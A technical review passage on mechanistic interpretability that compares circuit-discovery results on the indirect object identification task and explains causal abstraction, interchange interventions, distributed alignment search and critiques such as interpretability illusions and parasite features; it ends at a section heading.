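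Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% overlap as close to chance. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap was about twice the chance level, though still very low.

But a few shared edges can account for most of a circuit's performance. Chen and colleagues ran 20 penalised searches on IOI, and 7,382 different edges appeared in at least one of the resulting circuits. Only 11 appeared in all 20, giving an overall IoU of 0.15%. Yet with those 11 edges alone, the model chose the right name more than 90% of the time. This result suggests that repeated searches on IOI do converge on a common core, contrary to the researchers' conclusion, and that IoU obscures it by counting all edges equally.

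### Three edges that find the right name

Chen and colleagues then looked for the smallest part of this core that still worked. They found a chain of three edges that runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 10.7, and then to the output. With every other edge set to zero, the chain chose the right name 86.7% of the time.

They argue that even these edges are not indispensable, because removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Removing one edge breaks the chain as thoroughly as removing two, so the loss of the chain can't explain the drop by itself.

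Removing all three edges from the circuits Chen and colleagues had already found reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, close to chance. A search that excluded all three found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. But when they searched separately on prompts with each order of names, they found accurate circuits without the three edges. They take this as evidence that no essential core exists.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. If every prompt has the same order of names, a circuit can always output the first name, or always the second, without detecting which name is repeated. A circuit that is accurate on one order may therefore be solving an easier task. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 small itself partly relies on cues that work for only one order.

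The three-edge chain also shows that two circuits can be equally accurate while computing the answer very differently. In Wang and colleagues' account, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of names it attends to. In the chain, nothing from the prompt reaches the head's queries or keys, so where it attends can't depend on the words. If it attends evenly to the whole prompt, it lowers the logit of "John" more than that of "Mary", because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" only once. "Mary" then ends up with the higher logit without any of the steps that move attention from one name to the other.

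Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is correct, the chain should have little preference between the two names on DoubleIO prompts, where both occur twice, while the full model still favours "Mary".

### Does equal accuracy show equal computation?

Both studies found circuits that overlap little but perform similarly. Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that the circuits share one mechanism, while Chen and colleagues concluded that a model contains many competing mechanisms. Accuracy alone can't show which is right. In IOI, accuracy measures only whether the right name scores above the wrong one, so it is coarse even as a measure of behaviour. Two accurate circuits could score the right name higher by very different margins, use different intermediate steps, and fail on different unusual prompts.

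It is also unclear whether the full model uses these circuits. Chen and colleagues say that the circuits, unlike backup heads, are active in normal operation. But setting everything else to zero changes the inputs to the remaining edges, and an isolated circuit can produce the answer in a way that the full model does not, as happened with S2 hacking. A search over more than 32,000 edges has many chances to find such shortcuts. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how much of the accuracy comes from the search itself.

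When Chen and colleagues removed the first IOI circuit from the model, it got only 46% right, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. This counts against the two circuits being independent routes, because the model should then have been able to do the task using the second. Either some of the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is set to zero.

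Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that low-overlap circuits should be common. It makes three main assumptions:

- Each edge adds its own term to the residual stream, with no normalisation between layers.
- On the task's prompts, the edges' effects on the logits simply add up, apart from a small error.
- The model's preferred answer leads every other answer by at least a margin *γ*, and no circuit under consideration changes any logit by more than *δ*, where *δ* is less than *γ*/2.

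Under these assumptions, two circuits whose edges have nearly equal total effects will give the same answers as the full model, however little they overlap. Chen and colleagues argue that such pairs exist by comparing the number of possible circuits with the number of outputs that differ by more than a small tolerance. If there are more circuits than distinguishable outputs, at least two circuits must have almost the same output. If the difference between these numbers is large enough, some of these pairs will also overlap little.

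At most, this shows that the two circuits match each other. The third assumption includes the claim that they also match the full model. The counting argument also stops guaranteeing a match once there are enough prompts. The version of GPT-2 small that fits the proof has 156 removable edges, one for each head and MLP block, and so at most 2^156 possible circuits. Even if each prompt had only two distinguishable outputs, 156 prompts would allow as many combinations of outputs as there are circuits, so no two circuits would have to match. Even where the proof holds, it concerns only final answers, so it can establish only equal behaviour. The experimental results don't depend on it.

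### How many explanations can one network have?

Large models have too many possible circuits to check them all, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits in it that reproduced XOR perfectly.

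Each of the 85 circuits had, on average, 536 interpretations of its neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activations, for a total of 45,543. For any two circuits, a researcher could probably choose interpretations that match or interpretations that conflict, and either choice would fit the activations.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. The other checks for "A without B" and "B without A", and accepts either. They looked for ways to place each algorithm in the network so that swapping internal values had exactly the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159, including some for each algorithm.

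When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced this number, but only up to about four gates.

The totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. XOR also has only four input combinations, so few tests could expose a wrong interpretation. Language tasks would allow tests on many more inputs, but language models also have far more components to interpret. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether the problem is as severe in large models, though they argue that anyone who expects it to disappear should explain why.

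### New heads in old roles

Low overlap can also arise within one network as it trains. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance on IOI remained stable.

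To check whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step's effect passed through the expected kinds of head. For example, they compared the effect of S-inhibition heads on the name movers with the effect of all earlier heads. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. They didn't change sharply when individual heads changed roles.

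This is reasonable evidence that the three broad steps persisted, but up to half of a step's effect could pass through other heads, so other parts of the computation may have changed. The scores also measure only whether the expected kinds of head matter, not what rule those heads follow. On DoubleIO prompts, heads in GPT-2 small kept their usual roles even though the proposed rule made the wrong prediction.

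*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* shows more clearly why lists of heads differ. In Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" makes "Tokyo" more likely as the next word. For each of 19 kinds of relation, a search found the 80 heads whose removal best countered this effect. In the table, a recovery of 1 means that removing the heads restored all of the lead that the right answer had lost. Scores can exceed 1 because removal may make the lead larger than it was originally.

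| Heads removed | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Found by a search on the relation itself | 1.40 |
| Found by a search on all the relations together | 1.46 |
| Rarely found by the searches on single relations | 0.08 |
| Found by a search on related relations, leaving out the 80 heads from the combined search | 0.96 |

The rarely found heads had almost no effect, so some of the differences between the lists were probably noise. The sets in the last row had no heads in common with the set from the combined search, but removing them still restored nearly all of the lost lead. That suggests redundancy, although the two sets may contribute to the wrong answer in different ways.

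Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the "Hydra effect", in which other heads contribute more after an important head is ablated. They also cite earlier work on Llama-2 7B, in which several routes produced the same answer in parallel during step-by-step reasoning. Each route drew on a different part of the text, such as the question or the reasoning so far. Because these routes operate without any ablation, they are a better example of separate parts doing similar work than backup heads are. Whether they perform the same computation depends on whether the description of the computation includes where the information comes from.

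### Would stricter requirements leave a single circuit?

One reply is that low-overlap circuits are incomplete. In Wang and colleagues' toy case, a complete account of the model would include both subcircuits, so two teams that each looked for a complete circuit would find the same one. Chen and colleagues did test for completeness, but their test only requires the rest of the network to fail at the task, so a circuit can pass it and still lack parts that the full model normally uses.

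Many circuits that share few parts would probably fail Wang and colleagues' stricter test, which removes the same parts from the circuit and the full model and compares the results. But the original IOI circuit also failed this test in the worst cases, and checking every combination of parts is impractical.

Circuits overlap more when they are required to match the model's output more closely. Chen and colleagues tested this with another search method, Edge Pruning. When the goal was only to favour the right name, the lowest IoU between two IOI circuits was 0.064. When the goal was to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest IoU was 0.34. They suspect that the additional shared edges reproduce parts of the output that have little to do with the task. Even if those edges matter, an IoU of 0.34 means that about two-thirds of the two circuits' combined edges appear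 in only one of them.

Smaller units are a less promising way to find a unique circuit. Méloux and colleagues worked with single neurons and still found thousands of explanations, and Li and Subramani's neuron circuits varied greatly from prompt to prompt. But smaller units could reveal differences that larger ones hide. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so two bands could have used the same edge at different positions without affecting the transfer results.

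Repeating the search is a less demanding way to reduce noise. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running it at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This raised accuracy on their copying task by about 5 points.

Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem either, because, as Méloux and colleagues point out, one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify causally whatever it leaves out, but they did not test how many explanations would meet these requirements. Even if there were only one circuit, we might not be able to tell which algorithm it runs, since each circuit in their XOR network had hundreds of consistent interpretations on average.

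## How do interchange interventions test for a shared algorithm?

Fitting the neurons' activations was too easy a test for interpretations of the XOR networks. An interchange intervention is stricter because it requires a prediction. Researchers write down an algorithm with named intermediate steps and work out what it would output if one intermediate value came from a different input. They then make the same swap inside the network and check whether its output matches the prediction. This test can distinguish between two networks that give the same answer to every input.

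### Causal models at two levels

A causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from the others. An algorithm for adding three numbers might have inputs *a*, *b* and *c*, an inner variable *p* = *a* + *b*, and an output *p* + *c*. A neural network is a causal model too, with activations as its variables and rules that depend on its weights.

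Intervening on a variable means setting it to a chosen value instead of using its rule, then recomputing everything that depends on it. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, setting *p* to 9 changes the output from 6 to 12.

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, use the example of a vote. The detailed model has 99 voters, two advertisements that may influence them, and a count of the votes in favour. The simpler model replaces the voters with three groups and records only each group's total and which side won. A map τ converts any state of the detailed model into a state of the simpler one, in this case mostly by adding up votes. The simpler model is an abstraction if intervening first and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map first and then making the corresponding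 intervention:

$$\tau(L_i(x)) = H_{\omega(i)}(\tau(x))$$

Here *L* is the detailed model, *H* is the simpler one, *x* is an input, *i* is an intervention on *L*, and *ω(i)* is its counterpart in *H*. Some interventions on *L* have no counterpart in *H*. For example, forcing one voter to vote yes does not set any group's total to a particular value.

Work on neural networks mostly uses a version called constructive abstraction, in which each variable of the algorithm corresponds to a separate group of the network's variables and the map ignores the rest. Merging variables is legitimate only if it hides no differences that affect later results. Beckers and Halpern warn against replacing three variables with their sum if two settings with the same sum can lead to different outcomes. Merging *a* and *b* in the adding algorithm is safe because the output depends only on their sum.

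### Two ways to add three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied this theory to networks. Their test uses two inputs, a base *x* and a source *s*. Let *V* be an inner variable of algorithm *A*, and let *L* now be the location in network *N* that supposedly stores it. Write *A*<sub>V←s</sub>(*x*) for the algorithm's output on the base when *V* has the value it takes on the source, and *N*<sub>L←s</sub>(*x*) for the network's output after the same swap at *L*. The network passes if

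$$N_{L \leftarrow s}(x) = A_{V \leftarrow s}(x)$$

for every base and source. If the algorithm has several inner variables, each needs its own location and its own test.

Suppose one algorithm for adding three numbers stores *a* + *b* and another stores *b* + *c*. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 7).

| | Stores *a* + *b* | Stores *b* + *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Output on the base | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
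| Stored value on the source | 4 + 5 = 9 | 5 + 7 = 12 |
| Output on the base after the swap | 9 + 3 = **12** | 1 + 12 = **13** |

Ordinary inputs can't distinguish these algorithms, because both always give the right sum. A single swap distinguishes them. If the network outputs 12, the location doesn't store *b* + *c*, and if it outputs 13, the location doesn't store *a* + *b*.

An intervention can distinguish two algorithms only if they predict different outputs for the chosen source. Geiger and colleagues illustrated the method with the source (4, 5, 6), for which both algorithms give 12. The two predictions match whenever *a* and *c* change by the same amount between base and source, which happens in about 7% of pairs when the numbers are drawn at random from 1 to 10. The source (4, 5, 7) separates the two algorithms, with outputs of 12 and 13, but an algorithm that stores *a* + *c* would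 also output 13. The source (4, 6, 8) separates all three, with outputs of 13, 15 and 14.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies this kind of comparison to a version of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers. It tests the network's layers against five candidate algorithms. In one, the network has added nothing yet. In three others, it has added two of the numbers, with a different pair in each, and in the last it has the complete sum.

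A similar swap could separate two versions of the IOI algorithm, one in which the S-inhibition heads store the name to avoid and one in which they store that name's position. The base is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the source is the same sentence with the first two names reversed, so "John" is the repeated name in both. After the swap, the version that stores the name still avoids "John" and outputs "Mary", while the version that stores the position avoids the base's first name, "Mary", and outputs "John".

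### Scoring an imperfect match

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm on every swap, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps on which the two outputs agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[N_{L\leftarrow s}(x) = A_{V\leftarrow s}(x)\big]$$

*D* is the set of base–source pairs in the test, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that IIA is ordinary accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input.

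More generally, a swap is uninformative if the algorithm's output would stay the same. In one common test task, the input is four objects, and the answer is "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The obvious algorithm stores whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares the two results. If each pair matches half the time, half of all swaps of the left result leave the answer unchanged. A location with no influence on the output would therefore have an IIA of 0.5 in a network that does the task perfectly. On the adding task, such a location would score only about 0.07, so an IIA of 0.5 would be real evidence there, though it is no evidence on the matching task.

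An average also doesn't show which inputs the algorithm fits. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues tested the language model BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A known step-by-step algorithm had produced the labels for the sentence pairs. For each step and each candidate location, they took 1,000 examples that the model got right and tried a swap on all one million ordered pairs. They looked for the largest subset of examples on which every swap matched in both directions. For almost every step, they found a substantial subset in BERT, which was 88% accurate on new examples. The subsets were much smaller in an older type of network that was 46% accurate. However, only one swap in each subset had to change the algorithm's answer, so many of the matches may have been uninformative.

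The study also shows why finding the right information in a network isn't enough. Geiger and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the relation between the sentences' object phrases from BERT's activations. The probes found this relation at nearly every location, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few, so BERT apparently did not use most of the copies that the probes could read.

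### Distributed alignment search

So far, each variable has had a location of its own. In practice, one variable may be spread over many neurons, and each neuron may carry parts of several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "*p* and *q*" using two hidden neurons:

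$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

The network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8, and its output is correct for all four inputs. Suppose we think the first neuron stores *p* and the second stores *q*. Take *p* = 0, *q* = 1 as the base and *p* = 1, *q* = 1 as the source. If we replace the base's *p* with the source's, the algorithm outputs "true". But if we replace the first neuron's value in the same way, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs "false".

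The two neurons hold *p* and *q* exactly, but rotated by 20 degrees. This rotation, not the algorithm, causes the failure. If we undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate, and rotate back, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs "true".

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such rotations automatically:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer and token position in the network, and the number of dimensions to assign to each inner variable.
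2. Assemble training examples, each with a base, a source, and the output that the algorithm gives after the swap.
3. Run the network on both inputs and rotate both activation vectors. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector, rotate the result back, and let the network finish.
4. Use gradient descent to change the rotation so that the network's output moves closer to the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.
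5. After training, measure IIA on pairs of inputs that the search has not used.

For one variable, the activation vector after the swap is

$$h^{*} = R^{T}\big[(I-P)\,R\,h_x + P\,R\,h_s\big]$$

where *h_x* and *h_s* are the vectors from the base and the source, *R* is the rotation, *Rᵀ* undoes it, and *P* keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. The rotation is the main part of the alignment map, which says what part of the activations stands for which variable.

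The last step matters because a rotation of a 768-dimensional vector, the size used in GPT-2 small and the standard BERT model, has 294,528 adjustable numbers, so a search could fit its training pairs partly by luck. Geiger and colleagues reported IIA on the training pairs, using the best of three runs, so their figures may be somewhat too high.

All the algorithms tested solve the four-object task perfectly, but DAS gave them different scores on a small network trained on that task. The algorithm that stores both comparisons reached an IIA of 1.00 in the network's first layer, and a version that stores only the left comparison reached 0.99. An algorithm that stores the identity of the first object never got above 0.55. The best alignment of the two comparisons with groups of individual neurons reached only 0.73, so a researcher without DAS might have rejected the right algorithm.

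The choice of layer mattered just as much. By the third layer, IIA for the two comparisons had fallen to about 0.5, presumably because the network had already combined them into an answer. A failed test at one layer therefore doesn't rule out the algorithm elsewhere in the network.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same kind of training signal to adjust the network's own weights, so that swaps have the effects that a chosen algorithm predicts. This could produce networks whose algorithm is known, which could then be used to check other methods of comparison.

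### Has the network done the step yet?

A network can pass the test for *a* + *b* at a layer where it hasn't added anything yet. Suppose the layer stores *a*, *b* and *c* in three separate subspaces. If we replace *a* and *b* together with their values from another input, the output is exactly what the algorithm with *a* + *b* predicts. Replacing *b* and *c* together likewise matches the algorithm with *b* + *c*. Both algorithms are valid abstractions of this network, because an alignment map may map two stored numbers together to their sum.

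To test whether the network has already done the addition, researchers can try to split the subspace. If swapping part of it changes *a* alone, the network is still storing the numbers separately. Geiger and colleagues did this by training a second rotation inside the subspace that DAS had found. In the four-object network, they couldn't split the subspace for the left comparison to recover the first object's identity, and IIA stayed at about 0.5. This suggests that the network had computed whether the objects match.

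The result for BERT was different. The task was to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". A subspace appeared to store whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 1.00. However, it split almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 0.98. At that point, BERT represented the two words but had not yet computed how they relate. Two circuits could therefore both appear to store the same variable when only one has computed it.

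### Comparing two circuits

One way to compare circuits is to align both to the same algorithm. Researchers choose a location in each circuit and train a separate rotation there, using that circuit's own prompts. The circuits can be in different models or at different token positions, because researchers don't need to compare their activations with each other. They must, however, define the algorithm's variables for both tasks. For IOI and Colored Objects, a shared variable might be "which of the listed words to copy", with names in one task and colours in the other.

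The two searches should use the same kind of map and the same number of dimensions, or one circuit may pass only because its test was easier. Similar scores are also not enough to show a shared algorithm, because two circuits that each have an IIA of 0.8 on the same swaps can fail on different ones and agree on as few as 60% of the swaps.

The other way is to take an activation from the first circuit, insert it into the second, and check whether the second responds as it would to its own activation with the same content. Researchers don't need a complete algorithm for this test, which helps because, as Sun and Toneva note, it is often unclear how to write a plausible algorithm for a complex task. But they still have to decide which inputs should produce activations with the same content.

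Suppose two networks compute *a* + *b* + *c* and store an intermediate sum in the same format. The first stores *a* + *b* and the second stores *b* + *c*. On the source input (4, 5, 7), the first network stores 9. If we insert this 9 into the second network while it runs on the base input (1, 2, 3), the output is 1 + 9 = 10. If the second network also stored *a* + *b*, the output would be 9 + 3 = 12.

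How hard an exchange is depends on where the circuits are:

- **Same model, same layer and position.** The activations can go straight from one run to the other, as they did between prompts with rare and common words in the copying study.
- **Same model, different positions.** Researchers must first decide which positions correspond. A whole activation vector also carries information about its own token and place in the text, so it is safer to swap only the relevant subspace. Later heads must also be able to find the inserted information at its new position.
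- **Different models.** The vectors may have different lengths, and even if they don't, their directions have no reason to match. Researchers need a translation between the two sets of activations, which they should learn on some pairs of inputs and test on others. It should also be simple, because a flexible translation could do part of the computation itself.

A failed exchange is weak evidence that two networks use different algorithms. Both networks can store *a* + *b* but in different formats, in which case they would pass the first kind of comparison and fail the second. A successful exchange is more informative because it shows that the second circuit can use the first circuit's representation.

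Within one model, a useful compromise is to learn an alignment on one task and test it unchanged on the other, which avoids searching again for a match. Tang and colleagues ran this kind of test with masks in CodeLlama-13B.

### Why coarse algorithms pass too easily

A pass shows that the network and the algorithm agree on the variables, inputs and swaps tested, but not what the network would do with a value that no test input produces. If *a* and *b* range from 1 to 10, for example, their stored sum is never 50. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) therefore describes interchange interventions as weaker than interventions that set a variable to any value. It also proposes a stricter standard, in which each rule of the algorithm must correspond to its own part of the network. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even with simple alignment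 maps, a network can pass without using the proposed variable in its normal operation.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that a network uses an algorithm if that algorithm has few intermediate variables. If it has none, there is nothing to swap, so any network that gives the right answers passes, including both the sorting and the duplicate-finding networks that Sun and Toneva built.

Adding an inner variable to the algorithm doesn't always make the test more informative. Suppose an algorithm computes *a* + *b* + *c* in one step, stores the total, and copies it to the output. Any network that adds correctly will match this algorithm in the network's last few layers, however it computed the total. Swaps in those layers are therefore poor evidence of a shared method.

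The version of the four-object task in Geiger and colleagues' theoretical paper shows how many more tests are possible when an algorithm has useful inner variables. With three possible shapes, the task has only 81 inputs, so a test of behaviour has at most 81 cases. Swapping one of the two comparisons gives 6,561 combinations of base and source. Swapping both, each from its own source, gives 531,441. Many of these combinations repeat the same prediction, but getting the 81 answers right does not guarantee that a network will pass them all.

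Restricting the interventions can make even a detailed model easy to match. Beckers and Halpern describe two models with the same two variables, where the first variable determines the second in one model and the two are independent in the other. Suppose researchers can intervene on the first model only by setting its first variable, and on the second only by setting both variables to the same value. Under an older, looser definition of abstraction, each model then counts as an abstraction of the other, even though the first variable affects the second in only one of them.

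If a network matches a detailed algorithm, it also matches simpler versions that leave out some of its inner variables. The reverse doesn't hold, so two circuits that both match a simple algorithm may still differ in every step it omits.

The faithfulness tests that researchers use to find circuits have the same limitation. Geiger and colleagues show that such a test corresponds to an algorithm with an input, an output, and one inner variable, which records whether everything outside the circuit has been ablated. No variable represents a step inside the circuit, so a circuit can be perfectly faithful on two tasks without the test showing whether it uses the same steps for both.

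## When does passing an interchange test prove too little?

A coarse algorithm makes an interchange test too easy to pass, and a flexible alignment map can do the same. A trained map with enough freedom can itself produce the outputs the algorithm predicts, in which case a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is little evidence about the network.

Critics have raised three objections of this kind. The weakest objection is about maps so flexible that few researchers use them, and the strongest is about maps only slightly more flexible than the rotations in distributed alignment search (DAS).

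### Any network can match any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require rotations. It allows any reversible map between a layer's activations and a new set of coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with this much freedom, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

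- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation vector that makes the network give that answer.
- The network is wide and deep enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
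- The network solves the task.

None of these is very demanding. The second, for example, holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. Take the adding task again, with (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 7) as the source:

1. The map rewrites each activation vector so that every single coordinate identifies the input. This is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs.
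2. A swap puts the source's value into one coordinate and leaves the base's value in a spare one. The mixed vector therefore identifies both inputs.
3. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so the map can turn it back into any unused activation vector. If the algorithm stores *a* + *b*, the map chooses a vector that makes the network output 12. If the algorithm stores *b* + *c*, it chooses one that makes the network output 13.

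The network does nothing here except turn the chosen vector into an answer. The algorithm's predictions are all in the map.

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training would find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps made of reversible neural networks (RevNets). They began with the four-object task, where linear maps had found the two comparisons in the first layer but not in the third. With a RevNet, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the results no longer showed where the network stores the comparisons. IIA exceeded 0.8 even in networks with random weights, compared with about 0.5 for a location with no influence.

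One algorithm, the version that stores the first object's identity, still scored near 0.5 even with a RevNet. When the researchers cut the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, the RevNet scored over 0.99 on those examples, so it could memorise the small set but not the large one. The maps that researchers can train are weaker than the one in the proof.

One test on the indirect object identification (IOI) task used an algorithm with a single inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Pythia-410M begins to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map between the model and the algorithm gave near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at every stage, including before training. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

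The most troubling experiment for comparing circuits used networks whose algorithms were known. The task was to decide whether objects 3 and 4 match and at least one other pair, 1 and 2 or 5 and 6, also matches. One algorithm computes two "and" statements and joins them with "or", while the other computes the "or" first. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to run each algorithm, then tested both networks for both algorithms. With linear maps, each network scored almost perfectly in its second layer for its own algorithm and about 0.75 or 0.65 for the other. With RevNets, the scores for the two algorithms were nearly equal.

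A defender of interchange tests can reply that this is overfitting and that a map should have to work on new inputs. That requirement helped in one experiment but not in another. The IOI maps had been tested on new sentences with familiar names. When the names were new too, the researchers could no longer align a randomly weighted Pythia-410M, while the trained model still passed. In the experiment with two known algorithms, the inputs were random vectors, so practically every test case was new, but the RevNets still matched each network to the wrong algorithm.

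The better reply is that researchers should not use such flexible maps. This answers the objection in its extreme form, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some recurrent networks store sequences in a non-linear form, which a rotation would miss. They see no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much.

### Swaps through dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that even when the map is restricted to rotations, a swap along a single direction can change the output by a route that the network does not normally use. This requires a disconnected direction, which differs between the base and the source but has no effect on later computation, and a dormant direction, which can change the output but has the same value on all ordinary inputs. Swapping along either direction alone leaves the output unchanged.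 Swapping along a direction halfway between them transfers part of the difference in the disconnected direction to the dormant one, which can then change the output.

Their toy network takes a number *x* and has three hidden units, which hold *x*, 0 and *x*. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network normally returns *x* using only the third unit's value. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, which give hidden values of (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping in the source's value along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the base's hidden values to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as we would expect if the swap had replaced the stored number, but the third unit still holds 1.

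MLP blocks have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in the IOI circuit. They used DAS to find a direction that carries the position of the repeated name, first in the MLP block of layer 8 and then in the residual stream after that layer. Both locations lie between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for the MLP block. In the table, a drop of 100% means the correct name's average lead over the wrong one falls to zero.

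| Part swapped | Drop in the right name's lead | Share of answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

If the network uses the direction, removing the disconnected part should not change the effect. Removing it made little difference in the residual stream but eliminated most of the effect in the MLP block.

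In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that the inputs determine the directions in which activations vary, and that these can include dimensions that later components ignore. A genuine representation can therefore have a disconnected part. Their example is the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. When they remove its disconnected part, a swap from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

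That figure depends on whether the remaining vector is stretched back to unit length. Wu and colleagues don't stretch it, although Makelov and colleagues define a swap with a unit vector. With the stretch, the swap gives 5 and the third unit passes, but so does the supposedly illusory direction. Without the stretch, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the genuine one. Either way, the check can't pick out the illusory direction in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point that a disconnected part is not a fault in itself. Makelov and colleagues also concede that the labels are artificial in the toy case, because rotating the hidden units would swap the roles of the two directions. In a real model, such a rotation would have to mix different components.

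Wu and colleagues also call the IOI evidence weak, since an IIA of 4.2% would normally count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components contribute to the position signal, so a component that removes nearly half of the lead matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone.

The first row of the table is the better evidence for Makelov and colleagues. Swapping the whole MLP block slightly strengthened the right answer, so on ordinary inputs the block does not pass on the position signal in the way that the swap along one direction suggests. The hidden route is a discovery about the network's causal structure, as Wu and colleagues would say, but the question of whether two circuits do the same thing is about the routes they normally use.

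### Parasite features

A swap can also mislead when both of the directions involved are active on ordinary inputs. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe two directions that may have nothing to do with each other:

- A discriminative direction separates the inputs into two groups. Activations for one group lie clearly on one side, and activations for the other group lie clearly on the other.
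- A steering direction controls an output. Pushing the activation far enough one way produces one answer, and pushing it far enough the other way produces another.

A genuine variable must record something about the input and affect the output accordingly. A parasite feature is a false variable that the alignment map creates by joining a discriminative direction to an unrelated steering direction.

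One thought experiment starts with a normal English language model and adds one neuron. The neuron records whether the subject of the sentence is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1), but it has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. The model doesn't follow the false rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". It continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is".

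The model can still pass, as a made-up example shows. Suppose another direction controls the verb, with negative values for "is" and positive values for "are". Both sentences have a singular subject, so the activations, written as (gender, verb number), are (−1, −1) for the man and (1, −1) for the woman. A map can define one new coordinate as gender and another as verb number minus 1.5 times gender. For the man, the second coordinate is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. If we swap in the woman's gender value of 1 and keep the man's 0.5, the verb number becomes 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, and the model outputs "are". The verb changes because of the map's factor of 1.5, since nothing in the model links gender to the verb.

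A pure rotation can't multiply a difference in this way. If the direction is halfway between gender and verb number, the same swap moves the verb number only from −1 to 0, the boundary between "is" and "are". If the neuron's values were −3 and +3 instead, the verb number would reach 2, and the rotation would succeed too. Sutter and colleagues prove general versions of both results. A linear map can create a parasite feature if the two groups are far enough apart compared with the spread within each group. A rotation needs stricter conditions, including a gap between the groups that is large compared with the range of values along the steering direction.

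### Gender, verbs and carrying the one

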